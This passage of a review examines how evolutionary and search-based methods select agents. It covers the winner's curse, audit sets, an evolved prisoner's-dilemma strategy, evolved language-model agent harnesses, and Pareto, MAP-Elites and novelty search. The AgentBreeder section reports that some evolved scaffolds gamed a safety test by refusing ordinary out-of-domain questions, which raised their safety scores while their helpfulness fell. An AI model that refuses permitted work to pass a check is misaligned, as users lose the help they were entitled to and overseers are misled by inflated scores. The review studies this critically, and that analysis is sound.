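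If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever the test stops. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 such candidates might still accept up to five on average.

ZayxShawn tried this on Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, using 40 items to select changes and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, the model's answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. The greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72% to 100% of these brought no measurable benefit on the other items, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run. In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction that could be removed. PACE removed it and accepted no other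 changes, while 30% to 42% of the changes the greedy loops accepted were useless or harmful.

These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's because the amount of improvement available differed so much. Removing the harmful instruction raised accuracy by 57 points in one model and 74 in another, gains large enough for even a very strict test to detect. On TREC, progress came in several smaller steps. With 256 items, the 1.5B model's greedy loops accepted nearly six changes per run, most of them beneficial.

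The stake can reach 20 only if the candidate has at least eight more wins than losses, since 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. On 16 items, that means a measured improvement of at least 50 points. Hu and Tang tested the published rule on single decisions with new items, but not in whole runs. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points and the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 items, greedy decisions raised it slightly more than PACE decisions, by 0.50 points against 0.43. Strict tests are therefore most useful when most changes are worthless and a bad one does a lot of harm, and they do badly when progress depends on many modest gains.

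*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which corrects the reported score without changing the search. It is applied after the search has produced a shortlist. SIREN splits a separate pool of items in half, usually ten times. In each split, one half sets each candidate's weight and the other provides the scores. SIREN then averages the results and calculates a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

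This can make a larger search look better than an equally good smaller one. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave one system three candidates and another 50, all equally good, and scored each candidate on 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high for the first system and 4.0 points too high for the second, so the second appeared better in 94% of trials. SIREN's estimates were within 0.4 points of the true scores.

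But in the main experiments, SIREN estimated something close to the average quality of the shortlist rather than the quality of the winner. Its weights varied so little that a candidate with 40% accuracy got only 1.11 times the weight of one with 30%. Such an average is of little use to a researcher who wants to report one agent. On a set of maths and law questions, the highest score was on average 1 to 3 points above SIREN's target. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the apparent excess therefore seems to come from the difference between the two targets.

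None of these sources would trust the score the search used for selection, but they differ on whether stricter acceptance gives better agents. ZayxShawn recommends it as a default for noisy evaluations, while Hu and Tang don't recommend any of the rules they tested as a general remedy for reused items. Zhang and colleagues take no side because SIREN starts only after the search is over.

### What an audit set costs

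The simplest correction is an audit set, a group of items that the search never uses. The researcher scores the starting agent and the final agent on these items and reports the difference. Hu and Tang compared this estimate with others for 151 loops that had used 16 selection items. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random error.

| How the researcher estimates the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
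|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score, with each winner's lead shrunk by h² | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring two agents on a 64-item audit takes 128 evaluations. The loop uses 4 × 16 × 20 = 1,280, so the audit adds only 10% more evaluations and removes the bias. Shrinking the gains with the formula takes no extra evaluations and works on average, but it was off by as much as 8.5 points for particular tasks and models.

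The audit is still imprecise: its typical error was 5.7 points, and the average real gain in these loops was 6.2, so one audit often can't show whether a loop improved anything. Halving the error takes about four times as many items, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. For loops that had already used 256 selection items, the selection score had a smaller typical error than a 64-item audit (4.7 points against 6.7), although it was still biased upwards by 1.8 points.

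An audit set also gives inflated scores if the researcher uses it to choose the winner. Suppose ten finalists all have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher audits each on 64 items and reports the best score. The standard error is 6.25 points, and the highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the reported score will be nearly 10 points too high on average. The researcher should choose the winner first and then audit it.

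Duplicate items can also weaken the separation between selection and held-out data. Hu and Tang later found that 12 TREC questions in their held-out set were also in their selection pool, though removing them didn't change the conclusions. For agents that play games, the equivalent of a new item is a match with opponents or random events that the agent didn't face during selection.

### A more exact estimate of the same score

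More evaluation corrects only the part of the winning score that is due to luck. As ZayxShawn notes, PACE can't confirm improvements that its test items don't measure, and the same is true of an audit set made of similar items. If the fitness function is wrong, measuring it more precisely can even make the outcome worse.

In the earlier team example, the pure helper's true fitness is 0.40 and the ideal agent's is 0.375, although only the ideal agent gives reliable help. Suppose each evaluation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the researcher scores each agent once, the ideal agent wins 36% of the time by luck. If the researcher averages 100 evaluations of each, the ideal agent wins about once in 5,000 comparisons.

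## Testing whether the best individual has the trait it is credited with

Testing an agent on an audit set can confirm that it really scores well, but not that it is forgiving, honest or cooperative, because those labels come from whoever describes the agent. One recent winning agent is a good test case because its author published enough data for readers to dispute the description.

### The Paranoid Pacifist

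In *Evolving Personalities in Chaos*, Yildirim (2025) evolved prisoner's dilemma strategies under random shocks and had a language model turn the winner into a character. Each genome has 18 bits, where 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. Two bits set the opening moves, and the other 16 give a response to each possible history of the last two rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

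Fifty agents evolved for 100 generations, playing 150 rounds against each opponent. The program used roulette-wheel selection, took each of a child's genes from either parent with equal probability, flipped genes at a rate of 2%, and copied the top 10% of agents unchanged. Five kinds of shock could interrupt a match:

| Shock | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trembling hand | 5% per agent | The agent's move flips |
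| Economic crisis | 2% per round | All payoffs halve |
| High temptation | 10% per round | The lone defector's 5 points become 10 |
| Memory loss | 5% per agent | The agent forgets the history |
| Information leak | 5% per agent | The agent sees its opponent's intended move |

Yildirim then ran four tests on the winner. Two used tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

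| Test | Opponent | Result | Yildirim's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | Always cooperates, for 50 rounds | 25 defections | Unpredictable |
| Provocation | Cooperates, except in round 10 | Cooperates again in 2 rounds | Cautious forgiveness |
| Noise tolerance | Tit-for-tat, with one forced accidental defection in round 10 | Does not recover | Low (fragile) |
| Greed | Tit-for-tat, with the temptation at 10 points in rounds 20 to 30 | Defection rate changes by −12.1% | Low (principled) |

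GPT-5.1 used these results to name the agent "The Paranoid Pacifist" and described it as treating stable cooperation as a cue to defect. Only 4 of the winner's 18 genes are cooperative.

This winner is hard to reconcile with Yildirim's conclusion that chaos selects for resilient, forgiving strategies. It defects half the time against an opponent that never defects, and it doesn't recover from an accident. But in the caption of a graph of cooperation in the population, Yildirim suggests that stress "continues to select for defection-dominant strategies". Of the four tests, only the Provocation Test seems to support forgiveness, and an agent that cooperates every other round regardless of what its opponent does would pass it without being forgiving.

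The other labels are doubtful too. Against a constant cooperator, this kind of agent can meet only four different histories, so it must settle into a repeating pattern. The winner opens with a defection and then cooperates. From that start, only two patterns give exactly 25 defections, and both are completely predictable: strict alternation, or two cooperations followed by two defections.

The winner defects in round 1 of the noise test, so tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, and there may have been no steady cooperation for the accident in round 10 to disturb. The Greed Test can't measure greed, because the genome responds to past moves and not to payoffs. Unless some shocks were still on, the agent would have played the same moves without the extra temptation, and the 12.1% only reflects which part of its pattern fell in rounds 20 to 30.

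Yildirim still deserves credit for testing the winner's behaviour after evolution and for reporting results that don't fit the conclusion. Without that evidence, readers would have little besides a name to judge the winner by.

### What unevolved agents would score

A random agent provides a baseline for these tests, and for the Saint Test we can calculate its behaviour exactly. Only the two opening moves and four entries in the response table matter, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. Seventeen of them lead to constant cooperation, 17 to constant defection, and 16 to defecting half the time. A quarter of random genomes would therefore settle into the same rate of defection as the Paranoid Pacifist.

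The winner's small number of cooperative genes is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. A random genome has four or fewer only 1.5% of the time, but a random starting population of 50 has a 54% chance of containing at least one such agent. Defecting scores well against opponents with random response tables, so that agent could easily have the top score before any evolution happens.

Control runs with parents chosen at random would show how much selection contributed. The researcher keeps the mutation, crossover and population size the same, and still reports the top scorer at the end of each run. If these top scorers also have about four cooperative genes, 100 generations of selection aren't needed to explain that number. If they usually have seven, selection probably favoured defection, which would count against the claim about forgiveness.

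Random selection is different from random search, which draws new candidates from scratch. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that beating random search doesn't separate the effect of choosing parents from the effects of crossover and mutation. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) makes a closer comparison in a system that evolves language model designs. In long runs, the system's peak improvement was twice that of a version whose selection ignored fitness and experimental results.

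A rising best score can't replace this comparison. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best score in a control that chose candidates at random kept rising up to the eleventh step, while the individual scores fluctuated widely.

Rerunning the search with new random seeds tests whether it produces the same kind of winner again. If the winners of five runs all defected half the time against a cooperator, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of five random genomes all doing this is 1 in 1,024. If the five winners behaved differently, the Paranoid Pacifist would be only one of the kinds of winner this search can produce. Yildirim doesn't report how many times the search was run.

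An even simpler check is to score the winner again in new matches with new shocks. If it then scores below its rivals, the winner's curse probably explains its first place, and there is no success to attribute to its personality. In *AutoMem* (2026), a random search for memory systems for AI agents chose its winner on a small batch of tasks. On the full benchmark, that winner scored 63.0%, while the same agent with no memory system scored 65.0%.

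### Different payoffs, shocks and opponents

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport, Seale and Colman reanalysed the first tournament along with some newer data and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for success and the payoffs.

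The payoffs could matter just as much for the Paranoid Pacifist. High temptation occurs in one round in ten, so a lone defector gets 5.5 points on average, leaving aside the other shocks. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other would each average 2.75 points per round, slightly less than the 3 points for steady cooperation. If high temptation occurred more than 20% of the time, taking turns would pay better. Repeating the search with this probability at 0%, 10% and 30% would show whether the winner's frequent defections depend on it. If they do, "paranoid" is a misleading word for them, because they are a response to one setting.

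Researchers can also remove terms from the fitness function one at a time. Yildirim's agents are scored only on payoff, so the closest equivalent is to switch off one shock. Yildirim credits the trembling hand with producing forgiving agents and memory loss with favouring cooperative openings, although the Paranoid Pacifist, which evolved with memory loss, opens with a defection. But Yildirim compares only two environments, one with all five shocks and one with none. If agents recovered from accidents just as well after evolving without the trembling hand, something else would have to explain their forgiveness.

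If the same individual still wins after a term is deleted from the fitness function, that doesn't prove the remaining terms are right. In the earlier effort-division example, the pure helper would still win without the reward for announcements.

Changing the opponents can be even more revealing. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments with varying opponents and settings. These were the best strategies by median rank, on a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last:

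| Tournament | Best strategy | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| Fixed length, with noise | Grumpy | 0.140 |
| Random ending, no noise | Fortress4 | 0.013 |
| Random ending, with noise | Alternator | 0.304 |

Ten of the top 15 strategies in the first kind of tournament came from a project that had trained them for that format, but none of the ten made the top 15 in any other kind. Alternator came first in the last kind, although it just switches between cooperating and defecting and has little that could be called a personality.

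Grumpy's ranking also depended on the amount of noise. Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of flipping a move vary from 0 to 100%, and above 50% a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its designer intended. When they counted only tournaments with less than 50% noise, Grumpy dropped out of the top 15. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had found trained strategies among the best in noisy tournaments as well, so saying that a strategy performs well under noise means little without the noise level and the list of opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) warn in a later version of the tournament study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, that results in this field typically rest on a few rather arbitrarily chosen opponents.

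The Paranoid Pacifist opens by defecting and then cooperating. It evolved among its relatives, so this odd opening might be a handshake that relatives use to recognise each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found evolved handshakes in the strategies that were best at keeping invaders out of a population. A researcher could change the Paranoid Pacifist's two opening genes and test it again. If it then did much worse with its relatives but about the same with strangers, the opening would probably be a handshake.

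A test of resilience would expose one winner that evolved with shocks and one that evolved without them to the same shocks, against the same opponents. Yildirim's graph can't show which is more resilient, because it compares scores from two different environments. The software already stores past champions and can run tournaments between them, so this comparison would be easy to add.

### Measuring forgiveness and assigning names blind

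A researcher who wants to study forgiveness should define it before looking at the best individual. One option is to count how often the agent cooperates in the 20 rounds after a provocation and compare this with the same rounds of an unprovoked match. A forgiving agent soon returns to its usual rate of cooperation. The researcher should also report that rate, because an agent that always defects would show no lasting change either.

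Counting a strategy's cooperative genes is a poor substitute for measuring how often it cooperates, because many of those genes may never be used. Only 22% of the Paranoid Pacifist's genes are cooperative, yet it cooperates in half of its rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Glynatsi and Knight recorded what strategies did in play, including how often each one cooperated after every outcome. In a sample tournament they print, the first- and third-placed strategies both cooperated about 70% of the time overall, but they differed in forgiveness, which the overall rate doesn't show. Right after an opponent had exploited them, the first cooperated 48% of the time and the third only 28%.

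If an independent measure agrees with the label, the agent probably has the trait, though that doesn't show there was selection for it.

The name needs its own test, because a language model can write a vivid character sketch from almost any results. Researchers could give the model test results from random genomes without saying where they came from. If the model also calls these agents pacifists and enforcers, such names are no evidence that evolution produced a distinctive character.

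Another test is to give judges ten behaviour records and ten names in random order and ask them to match the pairs. A judge who guesses would get one pair right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Yildirim reports that the names accurately reflected the agents' main strategies, but describes no blind test.

An example in the appendix shows why a test is needed. Yildirim decodes a genome and calls it a forgiving variant of tit-for-tat. For three of the four possible outcomes two rounds ago, the printed table says to cooperate if both players made the same move last time and to defect if they didn't. This is win-stay, lose-shift, a different well-known strategy. If each pair of letters gives the agent's own move first, this agent would keep cooperating every other round with an opponent that always defects. After one accidental defection against a constant cooperator, it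 would defect in two of every three rounds for ever, so calling it forgiving is a stretch.

### Sixteen evolved language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually have noisy scores too. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the best agent from each of sixteen searches. Each agent was GPT-5.4 with a harness, meaning the instructions, tools and code around the model, and only the harness evolved. The searches combined four search methods with two starting harnesses and two benchmarks, one with 97 banking-service tasks and the other with 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Every winning agent and every starting agent attempted all the tasks eight times.

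Eleven winners had a higher average success rate than their starting agents, by up to 6.6 percentage points. The other five scored lower, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. All sixteen solved some tasks that the starting agent never solved in its eight attempts, and failed every time on some that it had solved. Here are four of them:

| Benchmark and harness | Search method | Change in success rate (points) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
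|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | AHE | +5.4 | 15 | 4 |
| Banking, MiniSWE | HyperAgents | +5.2 | 13 | 10 |
| Banking, Codex | A-Evolve | −2.2 | 9 | 8 |
| Terminal, Codex | A-Evolve | −2.0 | 1 | 3 |

None of the five drops is larger than about two standard errors, judging by how much scores varied between attempts. It is therefore fairer to say that these searches found no improvement than that they made the agents worse. Each search cost between $1,058 and $2,373.

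Some of the gained and lost tasks must also be due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt solves it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, only one of them would solve the task in nearly half of all comparisons. Testing the starting agent twice and counting the gains and losses between the two tests would show how much turnover to expect without any evolution.

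The execution logs give better evidence for some of the large changes. The starting agent solved one banking task in seven of eight attempts, while one winner solved it only three times and another only once. These two winners failed because they filed the customer's disputes with the wrong date.

Wang and colleagues also compared four versions from each search, including the starting agent and the reported winner, on tasks that the search had not used. The reported winner came first in only six of the sixteen searches, and the starting agent came first in three. Random choice would have picked the best version in about four. The ranking is noisy because each comparison used only 20 or 27 tasks, which is a good reason to profile several near-winners. If they score about the same as the winner but behave differently, the score didn't depend on the winner's personality.

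Removing parts of an agent to see what each contributes can mislead when the parts work together. One terminal agent scored 69.9% before evolution and 72.6% after. With only its new instructions it scored 69.1%, and with only its new setup code it scored 68.0%. Adding one part at a time would therefore make both look useless, even though removing either one from the evolved agent would make it look essential.

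Wang and colleagues compared each of sixteen such parts with a generic reminder to do things like check the tools and verify the results. Fifteen did better than the reminder, so their specific content seems to matter. But the study includes only one search for each combination of method, harness and benchmark, so its results don't show whether a search did well because of its method or by luck.

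### Gains in a model that never changed

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much apparent change comes from testing alone. They studied one language model, Qwen3-8B, rather than a population, as it trained on its own answers. They also ran the same evaluation on an unchanged copy of the model. Any gains and losses in the copy are measurement errors, and together they form what Xu and colleagues call a measured null.

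The unchanged copy answered each of 200 maths problems twice, and between the first and second attempts it appeared to learn six problems and lose nine. The model was set to give its most likely answer every time, but its answers still varied, mostly because the server processes many requests together. When Xu and colleagues used 128 answers per problem and counted only clear changes, the copy lost one problem and learned none.

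Another measure counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, the unchanged copy gained 7 of 25 problems, or 28%. When two successes were required instead of one, the copy's gain fell to zero, but the average gain over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the unchanged model was 5.8%. The null estimate is noisy, and Xu and colleagues needed about nine evaluations of the unchanged model before it became stable.

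Some changes were far too large to be noise. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, one form of self-training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved before. For unchanged copies of the model, that number was typically about eight. An agent can therefore improve on average and still lose real abilities, as Wang and colleagues suspected of their evolved agents.

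Another training method looked beneficial or harmful depending on the random seed. In three runs, it lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for every one it gained, so only the first run showed a net gain.

A check can also create a false result. After one model learned from a teacher that wrote long answers, the length limit cut off 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%. The evaluation counted the cut-off answers as wrong, so the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most abilities.

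### Costs and blind spots

If every agent in Yildirim's search plays every other once per generation, a full run takes 122,500 matches. The estimates below use that figure.

| Check | Cost for Yildirim's search | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Score the winner again | 980 matches for 20 repeats against 49 opponents, or 0.8% of a run | A fitness function that rewards the wrong thing |
| New seeds | One full run per seed | A bias that every run shares, such as one from the encoding |
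| Random selection | Up to one run per seed, or much less if only the last generation is scored | Which trait selection acted on |
| Different weights or payoffs | A set of runs for each setting | A fault that all the settings share |
| One term or shock removed | A set of runs for each removal | Effects that appear only when two are removed together |
| New opponents | 195 matches for one round against Glynatsi and Knight's strategies | Behaviour towards opponents that aren't on the list |
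| Profiles of near-winners | Four short tests per agent | Traits that all of them inherited from one ancestor |
| Independent measure of the target | Mostly the researcher's time | Whether the trait helped the agent win |
| Blind naming | Some model calls and a few judges | Whether the behaviour is an artefact |

For language-model agents, even a simple retest can be expensive. In one of the banking searches, Wang and colleagues spent $1,524 on evolution and $1,503 on running the starting agent and the winner through all the tasks eight times. Xu and colleagues put the cost at $282 for their additional seeds and $27 for the unchanged copy used to catch the single-answer error. Three of their seven controls cost nothing because they only required reanalysing existing records. Every training run had begun with an evaluation of the same untrained model, so the researchers already had eleven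 measurements of it.

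## Searches that do not rest on one score

The tests in the previous section examine a winner after the search. A researcher can also change how the search chooses parents, so that no single number decides which agents survive. This can help when the score ranks the wrong agent first or when the population loses its variety. It helps less when an agent wins by luck, and every method still leaves the designer a choice that can reintroduce an artefact.

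### Pareto selection

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Pareto selection keeps every agent that no other agent dominates. These agents form the Pareto front.

In the earlier team example, suppose the two objectives are helping and checking. An agent that spends effort on announcements is dominated by one that puts the same effort into helping or checking. The front therefore contains every agent that never announces, from the pure helper through the ideal half-and-half agent to the pure checker. The ideal agent now survives, which it didn't under the weighted sum, but it isn't ranked above the others on the front. If the researcher adds announcing as a third objective, selection has no effect, because doing more of one activity always means doing less of another, and so no agent dominates any other.

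*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used Pareto selection to look for systems that are both capable and safe. Its agents were scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model into a team, for example by having copies of the model debate an answer. The search started from seven hand-designed scaffolds and added ten new ones in each of 20 generations. The program tested each scaffold for capability and safety, grouped scaffolds with similar code, and found the Pareto front within each group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrote or combined scaffolds from these fronts. Grouping protects unusual designs because each scaffold competes only with similar ones.

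They ran the search three times, each with a different capability test. These are the results on held-out questions, in percent:

| Capability test | Capability, best starting scaffold | Capability, reported winner | Safety, best starting scaffold | Safety, reported winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 84.4 |
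| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 49.2 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4%, but the relative gains in the three searches were about 111%, 107% and 21%, so the average doesn't describe any of them well. They also report that capability stayed the same or improved, but the winner of the reading search scored lower on reading than six of the seven starting scaffolds.

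Some scaffolds scored well on the safety test by refusing to answer questions outside their domain. One from the science search scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where the starting scaffolds scored 85% to 87%. The helpfulness test revealed the problem only because it wasn't one of the objectives. Pareto selection can't remove such a scaffold, because the scaffold stays on the Pareto front as long as no other is safer.

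Rosser and Foerster still used a single score to choose the one winner they reported from each search. They excluded scaffolds that had gamed the safety test, then added up the scores of each remaining scaffold. Including helpfulness in the sum would not have been enough to reject the gaming scaffold described above, since its three scores total 176.0, compared with 172.8 for the scaffold they reported.

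Pareto selection avoids wrong orderings caused by badly chosen weights, but not those caused by badly chosen objectives. It preserves variety along the objectives but does not correct for lucky scores. If 50 equally good agents receive independent random errors on two objectives, an average of about 4.5 will be on the Pareto front. With three objectives, the average is about 11.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the best agent of each kind. The designer first chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. The program then repeatedly picks an agent from the grid, mutates it, and measures the child's behaviour to find its cell. If the cell is empty, the child fills it. If not, the child replaces the current agent only if the child scores higher.

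If helping and checking were the axes, the ideal team member would have its own cell and would not compete with the pure helper. But the cells would still hold weighted-sum scores, so a researcher who reported the highest score in the whole grid would get the pure helper again.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a search for realistic simulated users. Developers often test customer-service agents on language models that play customers, but these models are more patient and forthcoming than real people. The genome is a Python program that generates instructions for a set of personas, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious sceptic. A language model mutates the program, and each persona then talks to a fixed assistant.

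The fitness function has two parts, both calculated from 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. Human-likeness is the average probability, according to a trained classifier, that a conversation came from a real person. Coverage measures how well the personas match the range of real users:

coverage = 1 − (average distance from each real user to the nearest persona + average distance from each persona to the nearest real user) / (2 × average distance between real users),

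with negative values set to zero. The first distance is large if the personas miss some kinds of people, and the second if they behave like nobody in the data.

The score is a weighted sum of human-likeness and coverage, and the weight on coverage increases during the run as the number of personas per task rises from 5 to 8 to 10. The final results are consistent with equal weights. Changing the weights can change which program ranks best, even if the programs stay the same. For example, if one program has a human-likeness of 0.80 and a coverage of 0.40, and another has 0.60 and 0.65, the first ranks higher when coverage has a weight of 0.25, with a score of 0.70 to 0.61. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, with 0.625 to 0.60. The researchers picked their final program by its average validation score across all three numbers of personas, which at least avoids comparing an early score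 with a late one.

The grid's axes are human-likeness and coverage, the same two scores that determine fitness. This is an odd choice, because two programs in the same cell must have nearly the same fitness, so keeping the fitter one makes little difference. Programs that write completely different personas also have to compete for one cell if both their scores match. Most of the variety in the personas probably comes from the coverage term rather than the grid.

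Evolution raised both scores a lot, but the third column here compares the simulated users' average behaviour with that of real users in four areas:

| Conversations | Human-likeness | Coverage | Match with average human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 | 35.1% |
| Retail, evolved personas | 0.784 | 0.602 | 76.5% |
| Retail, real users | 0.953 | 0.614 | 87.8% |
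| General chat, default simulator | 0.073 | 0.002 | 37.3% |
| General chat, evolved personas | 0.990 | 0.533 | 49.7% |
| General chat, real users | 0.989 | 0.700 | 81.4% |

In general chat, the evolved personas score as human on the classifier as real people do, but their average behaviour is still far from human. They match people less well than the unevolved program's personas in one of the four areas, asking for and giving clarification (35.2% against 45.9%). The classifier learned to distinguish real people from the default simulator, so a persona can score well by being unlike the default simulator. The researchers added the coverage term partly because they anticipated this kind of exploit.

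The retail result has better support. In a blind test using 87 conversations, 16 judges took the evolved personas for humans 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. The search also gave similar results when the researchers replaced the 19 features with a general-purpose numerical summary of the text, or started it from purely cooperative traits. In live chats with 36 people, an assistant trained partly on conversations with these personas completed 36.4% of its tasks, against 29.5% for one trained only on the default simulator. With 239 chats in total, that difference is only a little over one standard error if the two groups were about equal in size.

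*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) also evolved programs that write personas, but rewarded variety without comparing it to real people during the search. Each program wrote 25 personas, who answered questionnaires, and six measures described how widely their answers spread. The search used AlphaEvolve and kept a separate elite for each measure, so a program could survive by being the best on any one of them.

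The program with the best average across all six measures wrote short first-person accounts of how a persona reasons, while the program with the best coverage wrote third-person descriptions of a persona's motives. Which persona generator is best therefore depends on the measure the researcher uses to choose one at the end.

Paglieri and colleagues then compared their personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality questionnaire that the search had not used. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, more than any baseline (the next best covered 54.1%) but only about two-thirds of what a separate sample of real people covered. They acknowledge that questionnaire answers are a proxy too. The two projects also have different aims. A customer unlike anyone in the data lowers the score in the first search but can raise it in the second, and a developer testing a product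 for rare failures may want such customers.

MAP-Elites preserves variety well along its axes, and it stops a score that ranks agents wrongly from eliminating whole types of them. But it can make the effect of luck worse, because the winner's curse applies in every cell. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) points out that a single lucky evaluation can determine both an agent's cell and its score. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), a grid of controllers for robot swarms held 2,937 solutions when each was evaluated once, but only 1,957 when each was evaluated five times. Retesting the stored solutions shrank the collection further, so some of the apparent variety was noise.

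*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a stricter version, in which a newcomer replaces an elite only if it is still ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had. This version also tests the elite again each time a newcomer loses. The extra tests sometimes show that an elite belongs in a different cell, and moving it can leave its old cell empty.

### Novelty search

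Novelty search drops the objective when choosing parents and rewards agents for behaving unlike earlier ones. The program describes each agent's behaviour with a few numbers and stores unusual behaviours in an archive. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)).

As agents fill one region, behaviour there stops being novel and earns less.

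*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared novelty search with ordinary fitness-based search on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. Fitness-based search rewarded a robot for finishing near the goal, while novelty search rewarded it for finishing where others hadn't. In 39 of 40 runs on the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal. Fitness-based search succeeded in three runs, and choosing parents at random succeeded in four. Robots that entered a dead end scored well, but the route to the goal passed through places with much lower scores.

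On an easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, although fitness-based search took about three times as many evaluations. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2. Novelty search did poorly because robots could always find somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside.

The results also depended on how the program measured differences in behaviour. When it recorded only how far each robot finished from the goal, it treated robots at the same distance but in different places as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path did no noticeable harm. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can do badly when the measures are unrelated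 to the task, so a long description of behaviour may be fine as long as it is relevant to the task.

Later work supports the maze result but not a general rule that novelty beats fitness. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), fitness-based search never solved either of two harder mazes, while novelty search solved them in 85 and 48 of 100 runs. A related method, which rewards behaviour that differs from what was predicted, solved them in 99 and 67. But the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that novelty alone does no better than fitness in tasks with very many possible situations and actions, so researchers often combine the two.

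Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) studied two ways to combine novelty and fitness in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, using robots that had to gather together or share a charging station. One adds novelty and fitness in a weighted sum. The other rewards novelty only among agents that meet a minimum fitness, which rises during the run. Both improved on pure novelty search, but the sum brings back the problem of choosing weights. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, found that a sum of quality and diversity was highly sensitive to the weight on diversity.

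Pure novelty search doesn't rank agents by fitness, so a wrong fitness ordering can't distort it. It is also the most direct remedy for lost diversity. It is still vulnerable to luck, since an erratic agent may look novel simply because it behaves differently each time. The distance measure can also introduce artefacts. If a researcher compares negotiators by the words they use, the search will produce varied vocabularies, perhaps from agents that all bargain in the same way. A deceptive agent found by novelty search would show that the genome can produce one, but not that deception is advantageous.

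Novelty search also doesn't determine which agent to report. To find a successful robot, Lehman and Stanley still had to check whether each one had reached the goal.

### Removing the fitness function

A more radical approach is to score neither performance nor novelty, as *TerraLingua* also did. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) used a system called Genesis to test whether evolution would continue without these scores.

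Genesis places 512 agents on a grid of simulated chemicals. Each genome's upkeep rises with its length, and the program rejects any child whose upkeep is too high. The program also loosens or tightens the constraints to keep 70% to 90% of agents viable. It removes lineages that are taking over and brings back old genomes when variety falls.

Sharma started with a score for acquiring energy, reduced its weight to zero over 2,000 generations, and continued each run to generation 10,000. Seven of the 12 runs kept evolving and five collapsed. Sharma identifies three kinds of failure: genomes used too many resources, one lineage took over, or mutations accumulated without making a useful difference. Without either of the two supporting mechanisms, more than 90% of runs failed.

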